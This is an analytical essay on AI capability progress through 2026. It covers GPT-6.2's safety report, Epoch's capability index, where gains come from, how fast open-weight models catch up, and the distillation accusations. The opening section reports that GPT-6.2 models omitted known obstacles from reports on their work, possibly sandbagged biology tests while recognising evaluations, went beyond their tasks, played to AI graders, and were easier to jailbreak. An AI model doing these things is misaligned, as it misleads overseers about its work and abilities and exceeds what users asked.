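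OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2, which Mowshowitz reviewed, covers the large Astra model and the cheaper Sol. Both did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but they were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also found that they were easier to jailbreak, and it changed which high-risk requests they refuse.

A new model may sometimes score lower because it recognises that it is being tested and holds back, which developers call sandbagging. GPT-6.2's scores fell slightly on some of OpenAI's tests of biological knowledge, although one outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 was sandbagging. Differences between the tests could also explain the results, but OpenAI did find that GPT-6.2 showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had.

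User complaints about GPT-6.2 are a different kind of evidence. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, collected reactions to Astra and found most of them negative. He says it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and often goes beyond the task. He also thinks it is very good at producing whatever an AI grader would rate highly. People who post opinions about a new model are not a random sample, and few of them compare it with the old version on the same request. Still, the complaints probably have some basis, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more work to do to make the models "nice to work with".

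The complaints are compatible with better test scores. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, the company's internal test of long professional projects. Test tasks usually specify exactly what a good answer must contain, but users often leave much of this out. A model can get better at following clear instructions and worse at guessing what users mean by unclear ones, and fine-tuning that rewards checkable results would tend to have this effect.

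### Gains that developers hold back

Developers also deliberately limit what customers get, most often because of cost. GPT-4.5 was too expensive for most uses. OpenAI now sells large and small versions side by side. Business Today's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance* reports that GPT-6.1 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE at about a fifth of the cost. On Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific work, Astra kept the highest score, 68.1 percent, but cost an average of $23.80 per task, compared with $5.47 for Sol. A customer who chooses Sol therefore gives up little performance in programming and more in science.

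A developer can make a smaller model by distilling a large one. OpenAI has not said whether it made GPT-6.2 Sol this way. If it did, customers who never use the large model would still get some of the improvement in its base. The smaller model does not match the large one in everything, though. OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra, but not Sol, had reached its "High" threshold for helping to improve AI systems.

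A developer can also turn an improvement into lower costs instead of higher scores, so comparing only scores can miss most of the gain. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work that takes several steps, GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points, and each task cost less than a third as much. OpenAI had cut standard token prices by only 20 percent, so the rest of the saving must have come from using fewer tokens and from a 60 percent cut in the price of cached input (text that the model has already processed).

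Safeguards limit access to a model's more dangerous abilities. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those of earlier models. They also block some legitimate users, whom OpenAI lets retry the request on a less capable model, so these users don't benefit from the new base on those requests. OpenAI planned to offer a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests, but only to a small group of separately approved users. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports a similar restriction on GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. Tests of the public products would therefore understate what OpenAI's models can do in cybersecurity.

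Even when a product is ready, developers often release it in stages. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 Sol to what it called trusted partners (Buntz, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, 2026). It also released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations before offering it to paying ChatGPT customers (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks*, 2026). Governments can also delay access. When GPT-5.6 Sol came out, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was unavailable to the public because of a US export-control directive.

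When a gain reaches the public therefore depends on which customers you count. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives the launch date as 17 November 2026. Mondo's *ChatGPT dobio novi AI model* reports that GPT-6.2 Sol began to reach ChatGPT's main chat the following week, and only for Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers. Free users still had no access.

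## Benchmark gains between base models and within them

How much a new base model appears to improve depends heavily on the test, as GPT-4.5's results show. Single tests also stop being useful once most models score near the top. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) reduces both problems by placing many benchmarks on one scale. This makes it possible to track OpenAI's scores from GPT-4 onwards and compare them with when its base model probably changed.

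### How the index works

The ECI borrows a method from educational testing that compares students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI score), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39 percent on WeirdML and 25 percent on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59 percent on WeirdML and 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

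Epoch estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together, using only benchmark scores. It can compare two models that never took the same test if other models' scores link their tests. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. If Epoch has results for a model at several reasoning settings, it uses the highest score on each benchmark, so using more compute on each answer can also raise a model's place on the index.

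Only differences between scores are meaningful, because Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A gain of 10 points is meant to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When it launched the index, Epoch found that 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. By that rule, the 27 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 correspond to tasks about 40 times as long.

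METR's measure mostly covers long programming tasks. It has nearly run out of tasks that are hard enough, and METR said in May 2026 that its readings above 16 hours were unreliable. The measure is also one of the 59 benchmarks in the index, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

Most scores have a 90 percent interval of three to six points, and the interval for GPT-4 is wider. The two anchor models have no interval because Epoch fixed their values. Each new result can move the whole scale, so comparisons are safest within a single edition. Epoch listed GPT-6 Astra at 166 in one edition and 169 in a later one, and GPT-5.2 has appeared at both 152.0 and 153.3. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that a new statistical method moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.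 Epoch can also use the method to estimate the chance that one model is better than another. GPT-6 Astra has a 72 percent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99 percent chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

### OpenAI's gains, step by step

The scores below come from the edition that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026. The last column is based on the lineage evidence discussed earlier. For o1 and o3, it follows the common view among outsiders that OpenAI trained both from GPT-4o's base, though OpenAI has not confirmed this.

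| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval | New base? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 | Probably |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 | Probably not |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 | Yes, larger |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 | Probably not |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Anchor | Possibly GPT-4o's, updated |
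| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6–150.8 | Probably not |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 | 151.7–155.1 | Disputed |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 | Disputed, lower loss |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 156.5 | 154.6–158.4 | Probably not |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.7 | 156.4–161.5 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 (general release) | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 | Possibly |

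GPT-5.2 scored 27.1 points above GPT-4. GPT-4o added 2.6 of these points, and it probably had a new base but may also have been a smaller model. Another 21.2 points came between GPT-4o and GPT-5, probably on one base model with some later text added to its training. The last 3.3 came with GPT-5.2, whose base is disputed. So about 78 percent of the gain probably came without a newly pretrained base. Even if OpenAI changed the base for o3 or GPT-5, the step from GPT-4o to o1 accounts for 13.9 points in seven months, half of the total. The intervals for GPT-4 and GPT-4o overlap almost completely, but o1 is clearly above both.

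Two pairs of Chinese models provide a check, because the models in each pair share a base. DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.6 points above DeepSeek-V3, which came out less than a month earlier. Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B in July 2025, and the one that reasons at length scored 5.7 points higher than the one that doesn't. Both gains are less than half of OpenAI's 13.9. Some of OpenAI's larger gain may therefore have come from seven months of other work, including mid-training. Or GPT-4o may have been less thoroughly fine-tuned before reasoning training than the Chinese models were.

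GPT-4.5 is the best test of what a larger base model adds without reasoning training. It scored 8.3 points above the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, but OpenAI had also improved its fine-tuning by then, so the larger base may not account for the whole gain. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model without reasoning training, scored 137.5 two months later, almost the same as GPT-4.5. Even if the larger base supplied the whole gain, reasoning training had already given OpenAI a larger one.

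Scores can differ just as much within one version number. GPT-5.5 Instant, which gives quick answers, scored 143.6, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which works longest on each answer, scored 161.7. OpenAI has not said whether the two share a base. If they do, fine-tuning and inference compute account for the 18-point difference.

### How much of the gain does base-model loss explain?

The loss of OpenAI's released base models on OpenAI's own code fell by only 0.042 from GPT-4 to GPT-5.3 Codex, while the index rose by 30 points. To estimate how many of those points might come from better base models, we need a rough idea of how much extra pretraining raises the index.

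Llama models are useful here because Meta trained several sizes with nearly the same recipe and the same amount of text. In Epoch's table, Llama 2 rises from 98.4 with 7 billion parameters to 113.6 with 70 billion, so ten times the compute added 15 points. Llama 3.1 rises from 115.4 with 8 billion to 125.5 with 70 billion, or about 11 points per tenfold increase in compute. From 70 billion to 405 billion it gains only 3.5 more, or about 5 points per tenfold increase.

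By the estimate given earlier, the small fall in loss from GPT-4 to GPT-5.3 corresponds to a two- to threefold rise in effective compute. At 5 to 15 points per tenfold increase, better prediction would account for between 1 and 7 of the 30 points. This calculation is crude because the Llama scores have wide intervals, mid-training can prepare a base model for reasoning without much effect on its loss on code, and any benefit from smaller, cheaper base models is ignored. Still, the result fits Mowshowitz's view that OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from post-training.

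### Did the index speed up in 2026?

From GPT-5.3 Codex to GPT-6.2, OpenAI's loss fell about ten times as fast as it had since GPT-4, but scores on the index did not accelerate comparably. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a nearly straight line since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024, when the rate rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. The index and the time horizon both accelerated while OpenAI's base-model loss was almost flat.

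GPT-6 Astra was close to the existing trend. The straight line fitted to record-setting models up to June 2026 gives a score of 165.3 for its release date, and Lee puts it at 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The scores of OpenAI's models rose somewhat faster than the line, by about 10 points in the seven months from GPT-5.3 Codex to Astra, or 17 points a year. But if each score could independently be off by three points in either direction, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 24 points a year.

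The autumn releases are harder to interpret. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166 in October, level with Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it scored 174. The trend line gives about 168 for that date, with a 90 percent range of 164 to 174. However, Epoch had by then raised GPT-6 Astra from 166 to 169. If the new edition also added three points to Fable 5.2's score, the model was only about three points above the line. Bogaart and colleagues call the result "just one data point". Anthropic has published no loss record, so nobody outside the company can say whether a better base model was responsible.

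*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes those two models as the top two on the ECI. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gained 5 points over GPT-6 Astra in about eleven weeks on the Intelligence Index, which uses a different scale from the ECI. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol roughly matched GPT-6 Astra on that index at about 15 percent of the cost per task. These results could be the start of an acceleration, though two releases are too few to establish one.

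Saturated benchmarks might be hiding some of the progress. The ECI has no maximum, but most of its component tests do. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Both tests are in the index. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a rise from 50 to 51 percent implies a gain of 0.2 ECI points, while a rise from 98 to 99 percent implies a gain of 3.3. Near the top, a single badly marked question can therefore matter as much as months of progress. This could easily blur a modest acceleration, but it is unlikely to hide a tenfold one, because Epoch keeps adding harder tests and Fable 5.2 still set a clear record.

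Diminishing returns are another possibility. If the loss floor is 0.5, the fall in loss from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2 took about ten times the effective compute. At the 5 points per tenfold increase seen in the largest Llama models, better base models would have added about 7 points a year, leaving roughly half of the trend to fine-tuning and inference compute. At 15 points per tenfold increase, they would have added 20 points a year, more than the whole trend. Either a better base model now adds far fewer points to the index than it did for small models, or fine-tuning is adding less than it did in 2024 and 2025. The higher floor makes the trend even harder to explain.

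Loss on code may also be a poor guide to scores on the tests in the index. In Lee's breakdown by subject, Astra performs like a model with an ECI of 170 in mathematics, a record, but like one at 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. If predicting code better led directly to better software engineering, Astra should be strongest there. Repairing a large program also takes planning, tool use and recovery from mistakes, which fine-tuning affects heavily.

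The most likely explanation combines the last two. Base models probably contributed more to the index in 2026 than before, while the gain per unit of effective compute and the contribution of fine-tuning were both too small to produce a matching jump.

### Do some companies have a secret advantage?

A regression study seems to give almost the opposite account of where progress comes from. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to training compute. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, most of them open models from a public leaderboard. Their main measure was the MMLU-Pro exam, with scores corrected for guessing. They fitted this equation:

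ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀ C + period effect + company effect + remainder

Here y is the score and C is the training compute. The period effect captures methods that spread through the whole field, and the company effect captures a developer's lasting advantage at a given amount of compute. The remainder is specific to each model and includes the effect of its fine-tuning. The estimated β is 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 50 percent to 69 percent.

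Mertens and colleagues estimate how much each factor contributes to the differences among models by averaging its contribution over every order in which the factors can be added. If a new base model adds 10 points when it is added first and 20 when it is added second, its average contribution is 15. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32 percent of the variation and company effects about 14 percent, while 47 percent is specific to individual models. The study's summary gives a range of 14 to 18 percent for company effects, though they reach 34 percent in some of the study's smaller samples.

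Dividing a company's effect by β and raising 10 to the result converts the effect into a multiple of compute. Microsoft's effect is 1.407, so its models performed as though they had about 60 times as much compute as those of small developers. OpenAI's effect corresponds to about 10 times, but its standard error is nearly as large as the effect, and the range within two standard errors runs from a fifth to about 600 times. The results therefore don't establish whether OpenAI had an advantage of this kind. Compute efficiency also varied widely among models from the same company. After adjusting for company and date, a major developer's model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

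The figure of 80 to 90 percent comes from a separate calculation for the best models, which compares the scores of Llama 2 70B (30.2 percent) and GPT-4.5 (84.6 percent). The gain is 2.5 on the equation's logarithmic scale. Compute contributes 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company effects 0.3. GPT-4.5's remainder subtracts 1.3 relative to Llama's, because GPT-4.5 did worse than the equation predicts for its compute.

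The weak point in this comparison is the estimate of GPT-4.5's compute. The study uses an outside figure of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, 130 to 200 times the leaked figure for GPT-4, which is hard to believe given the number of chips OpenAI had. If the true figure were a tenth as large and the rest of the equation stayed the same, compute would contribute 2.1 instead of 2.9, and the negative remainder would shrink to −0.5. Compute would still be the largest factor. Mertens and colleagues found the same general pattern when they left out every model whose compute estimate came from that source.

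The study's results for large models suggest a bigger correction. Among the major developers' models, β is only 0.47 for the half with the most compute, compared with 1.10 for the other half. With the lower value, the rise in compute from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 would contribute about 1.7. Shared progress would then be worth as much as multiplying compute by about 50, compared with 7.5 in the full sample. Errors in the compute estimates for closed models tend to lower β, so 0.47 may be too low. Even so, the study's headline figure probably overstates the contribution of compute at the frontier.

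The findings of Mertens and colleagues seem to conflict with OpenAI's record mostly because the two cover different models. The researchers excluded reasoning models because they lacked data on inference compute. This left out o1 and its successors, which accounted for most of OpenAI's gains on the ECI after GPT-4o. When the researchers added ten reasoning models back, compute mattered less at the frontier, though it was still the largest factor. MMLU-Pro also tests a lot of knowledge, where pretraining helps most. The researchers' comparison also ends with GPT-4.5, for which OpenAI greatly increased pretraining, whereas most of its other products up to GPT-5.2 relied on other improvements.

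Mertens and colleagues argue that no company is likely to stay ahead without more compute than its rivals. But OpenAI's reasoning models show that a new kind of fine-tuning can also advance the frontier, at least for a time. The argument may still hold if compute includes what companies use for reinforcement learning and experiments, which the study doesn't measure.

For models below the frontier, company methods matter much more. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach 15 percent on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, and company effects contributed about as much as shared progress. The study counts the use of a stronger teacher model as part of a company's advantage. The teacher's training compute doesn't appear in a distilled model's total, so a small distilled model can look very efficient.

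### Are developers just tuning for the tests?

Benchmark scores tend to reflect whatever developers trained for, a criticism that applies to both the index and the regression. Reinforcement learning for reasoning works best on problems with checkable answers, and most benchmarks use such problems. If tuning raises test scores more than ability on other work, the ECI overstates the gains from fine-tuning. Test questions in the pretraining text could similarly inflate a new base model's scores.

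Combining many benchmarks limits how much a developer can raise a model's overall score by tuning for one of them. If a model has results on 20 equally informative benchmarks and its developer inflates one of them by the equivalent of 20 ECI points, its overall score rises by only about one point. Epoch also runs some tests itself and uses independent leaderboards, so it doesn't depend on the results companies choose to publish. Combining benchmarks is less effective against tuning for a whole category. At least six of the index's benchmarks are in mathematics, and training on competition problems could raise a model's scores on all of them.

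Such gains are still real if they carry over to new problems. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's success on an olympiad held after its base model's training data ended is good evidence that they do in mathematics. The evidence from office work is less encouraging. Mantell and Stewart describe a test in which Epoch gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that they could not yet do its staff's jobs. Hong repeated the test with newer models, and none of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These results show that a high ECI score is a poor guide to whether a model can replace a worker, but the index gains may still reflect real improvement, since a model can improve a great deal and still fall short of that standard.

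Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than developers of closed ones, so the index may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

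## How quickly rivals have caught up

A leading developer can have three kinds of lead, and their lengths can differ by months. It can be ahead of its nearest closed rival, another company that sells access to its models but keeps the parameters private. It can be ahead of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Its best internal model can also be ahead of the one it sells.

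One example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff could use from 24 February 2026, according to the blogger scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Anthropic announced it on 7 April but gave it only to about forty vetted partners. The public got a related model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, so Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones for about 105 days. scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached that level when it was generally released in July, three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and almost four and a half months after Anthropic's staff began using it. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot announced a week later, had a lower estimated score of 155.5.

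Such delays aren't new. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) points out that GPT-4's lasted 218 days. Most published lags are measured from one public release to another, so they miss the time a model spends inside the company before release.

Lag estimates also measure how long ago the frontier was at the follower's present level, because nobody yet knows how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. These two periods can be very different after a big jump at the frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but Claude Fable 5 was already nine points higher.

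### First place on Epoch's index

GPT-4 held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place then changed hands 17 times by summer 2026, with a median time at the top of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months.

These figures understate how long a company can stay ahead, because some models lost first place to a newer model from the same developer. Globaia, a website that plots Epoch's data, counts only 12 times that the lead passed from one laboratory to another, from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2, which set the record of 174 in November 2026. If both counts are right, at least five of the 17 changes were between models from the same company.

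By Epoch's later figures, GPT-6 Astra led for about nine and a half weeks, from 3 September 2026 until Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. That lead was uncertain because Claude Opus 5.5 was so close behind. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2, but both Epoch and Artificial Analysis ranked it second.

Google was slightly further behind, and its Gemini 4 Argon matched Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index only in October. Google released three more Gemini 4 models between 10 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin (2026). Google says one of them, Gemini 4 Neon, came third on the Artificial Analysis index. The order changes often, and the companies are sometimes tied. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were tied at the top of that index until GPT-5.5 moved three points ahead, aicentral reported.

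### How far behind are open-weight models?

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it estimated an average gap of four months, or 8 points on its index.

For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model available and finds the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. To test significance, Epoch repeatedly resamples the benchmark results and re-estimates all the scores. The open model counts as caught up if it scores higher than the leading model in at least 5 percent of the samples. This test is generous, and the average lag rises to six months if the open model's estimated score must be higher than the leading model's.

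The lag for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, depends heavily on which test is used. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which Google had released five months earlier, so it was five months behind on the strict test. On the generous test, the lag would be less than two and a half months if GPT-5.2 (153.7) also counted as matched but GPT-5.3 Codex (155.9) did not.

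*How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, uses a simpler method. It sets score thresholds on 17 benchmarks, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time from when a closed model first crosses each threshold to when an open model does. The current lag is four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on. Thresholds that no open model has crossed yet don't count, so a recent jump by the leader doesn't affect the result.

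The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also measured the lag. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and almost seven months behind on the long attacks. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

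The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the same model and found its overall ability on par with that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). Z.ai itself places the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, which would make it at most two months behind.

| Test of GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
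| Z.ai's own claim, coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Under 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 months |
| Cyber benchmarks (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| Agent benchmarks (Cloutier and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
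| Long cyber attacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Kimi K3's estimated lag varies even more between tests, so a lag figure means little unless the test is named. scaling01 puts the model about 1.5 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which heavily weights agent tasks and short coding problems, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index.

### Is the lag halving?

Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis claim that open models catch up twice as fast in each era of AI as in the one before. They divide the record into early scaling, reasoning and agents, and measure how long open models took to match each era's first important closed model on benchmarks chosen for that era. Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 17 months after OpenAI released it. An updated DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months, and Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5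 after 4.8 months.

The trend is weak because it rests on three data points, and it depends on which models are compared. Open models took 6 months to pass GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same agent benchmarks. The initial gaps also differed. Llama 2, the first open model in the comparison, was 35.8 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the original DeepSeek-R1 was 12.1 points behind o1. Open models therefore caught up faster in the reasoning era partly because they started closer.

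Other evidence conflicts on whether open models' lag is growing. The WeirdML team finds that it was shortest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since, while AISI finds that it has shrunk in cybersecurity. Epoch's increase from three to four months compares an average over almost three years with one over five months, so the timing of a few releases could easily explain it. Open models have probably stayed within a year of the frontier since 2025, but their lag shows no reliable trend within that range.

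### Why the real lead may be longer

CAISI's results support Epoch's view that benchmarks can overstate the abilities of open-weight models. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent, slightly above Claude Opus 4.8's 97.1. But on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent, compared with 60.7 for Opus 4.8 and 78.0 for GPT-5.5.

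Poor hosting is one possible reason for low scores on private tests. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside companies, whose software can make a model slightly worse. The WeirdML team says this may inflate its figure of eight to ten months. Poor hosting is less likely to explain the PortBench result, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first checked that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores.

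Long tasks also seem to favour the leaders. In AISI's 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has only a few simulated networks. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked a cyber skill or lost track of a long plan. A reader's comment on the WeirdML analysis cites a similar METR finding that the November 2025 version of Kimi K2 could complete 58-minute tasks half the time, but could reach 80 percent success only on 15-minute tasks. This was about the level of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released more than eight months earlier.

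A follower may also match the leader in some subjects and remain far behind in others. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks, and the model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. But two dozen of the benchmarks covered vision or agents, and none of the 35 seriously tested advanced mathematics. When Epoch ran Kimi K3 on FrontierMath, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

Moonshot's list also left out cybersecurity. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) compares Kimi K3's results with Dario Amodei's claim in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, but Moonshot's benchmarks can't show whether he was right. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index, at the low end of Amodei's range.

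The evidence on reliability is mostly anecdotal. Kimi K3 scores higher than Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own benchmarks, but SemiAnalysis's staff still prefer Fable for daily work. They say this is because Anthropic has built better software around its model and because developers can train for public tests. The software is part of the leader's product, but copying it is a separate task from matching the model.

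### How followers catch up

Followers have much less compute. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In that essay, Anson Ho asks whether followers can compensate by using their compute more efficiently.

Rivals catch up partly by copying methods. Researchers read papers, talk to each other and change employers, and sometimes just knowing that something works helps. After OpenAI released o1, several laboratories built reasoning models within months. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, though the o1 figure is very uncertain. Copying still takes time because a follower has to find out which details matter and then do its own training run, and the leader keeps improving meanwhile.

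Ho doubts that copying gives followers much of an advantage, because leaders can read the followers' papers too. Staff also move in both directions, and the leaders pay more. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

The falling cost of any given capability helps followers more directly, because they can eventually afford what only the leader could before. It does not slow the leader down. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from at most a year earlier.

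Distillation most clearly favours followers, because a model gains much from it only when its teacher is stronger. Ho thinks it could let a company reach broadly similar performance with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. The student model can't be too small, however. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1 scores 79.8 percent, while a model distilled from it with 32 billion parameters scores 72.6 percent and one with 1.5 billion scores 28.9 percent. Ho also expects followers to need their own reinforcement learning, since a model learns some kinds of reasoning only through trial and error. Rivals also can't distil a model that its developer keeps private, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

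### The distillation accusations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said it had identified the three developers with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and information from other companies.

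The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026) breaks the total down into over 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. Ho says MiniMax might have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, or about 7,700 per exchange. At the same length, Moonshot's exchanges would contain about 26 billion tokens and DeepSeek's only 1.2 billion. Distilling R1 into another model takes about 4 billion tokens, so MiniMax and Moonshot could have collected enough to improve their models substantially, while DeepSeek's share looks small. Even a small share could be useful, though, because a follower can also use a stronger model to grade its own model's answers, which needs far less text.

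In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had seen. The same month, researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 (Axios, *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

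The accused companies have mostly not responded. The three that Anthropic named in February had not replied when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, noted that DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's claims either. Z.ai did not answer Axios, and Alibaba did not answer the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. China's commerce ministry gave the fullest reply, calling the American claims groundless and describing distillation as a common practice that US companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

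Some independent researchers are also sceptical of US officials' accusation that Moonshot stole intellectual property to make Kimi K3. They pointed to the lack of evidence and to the model's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

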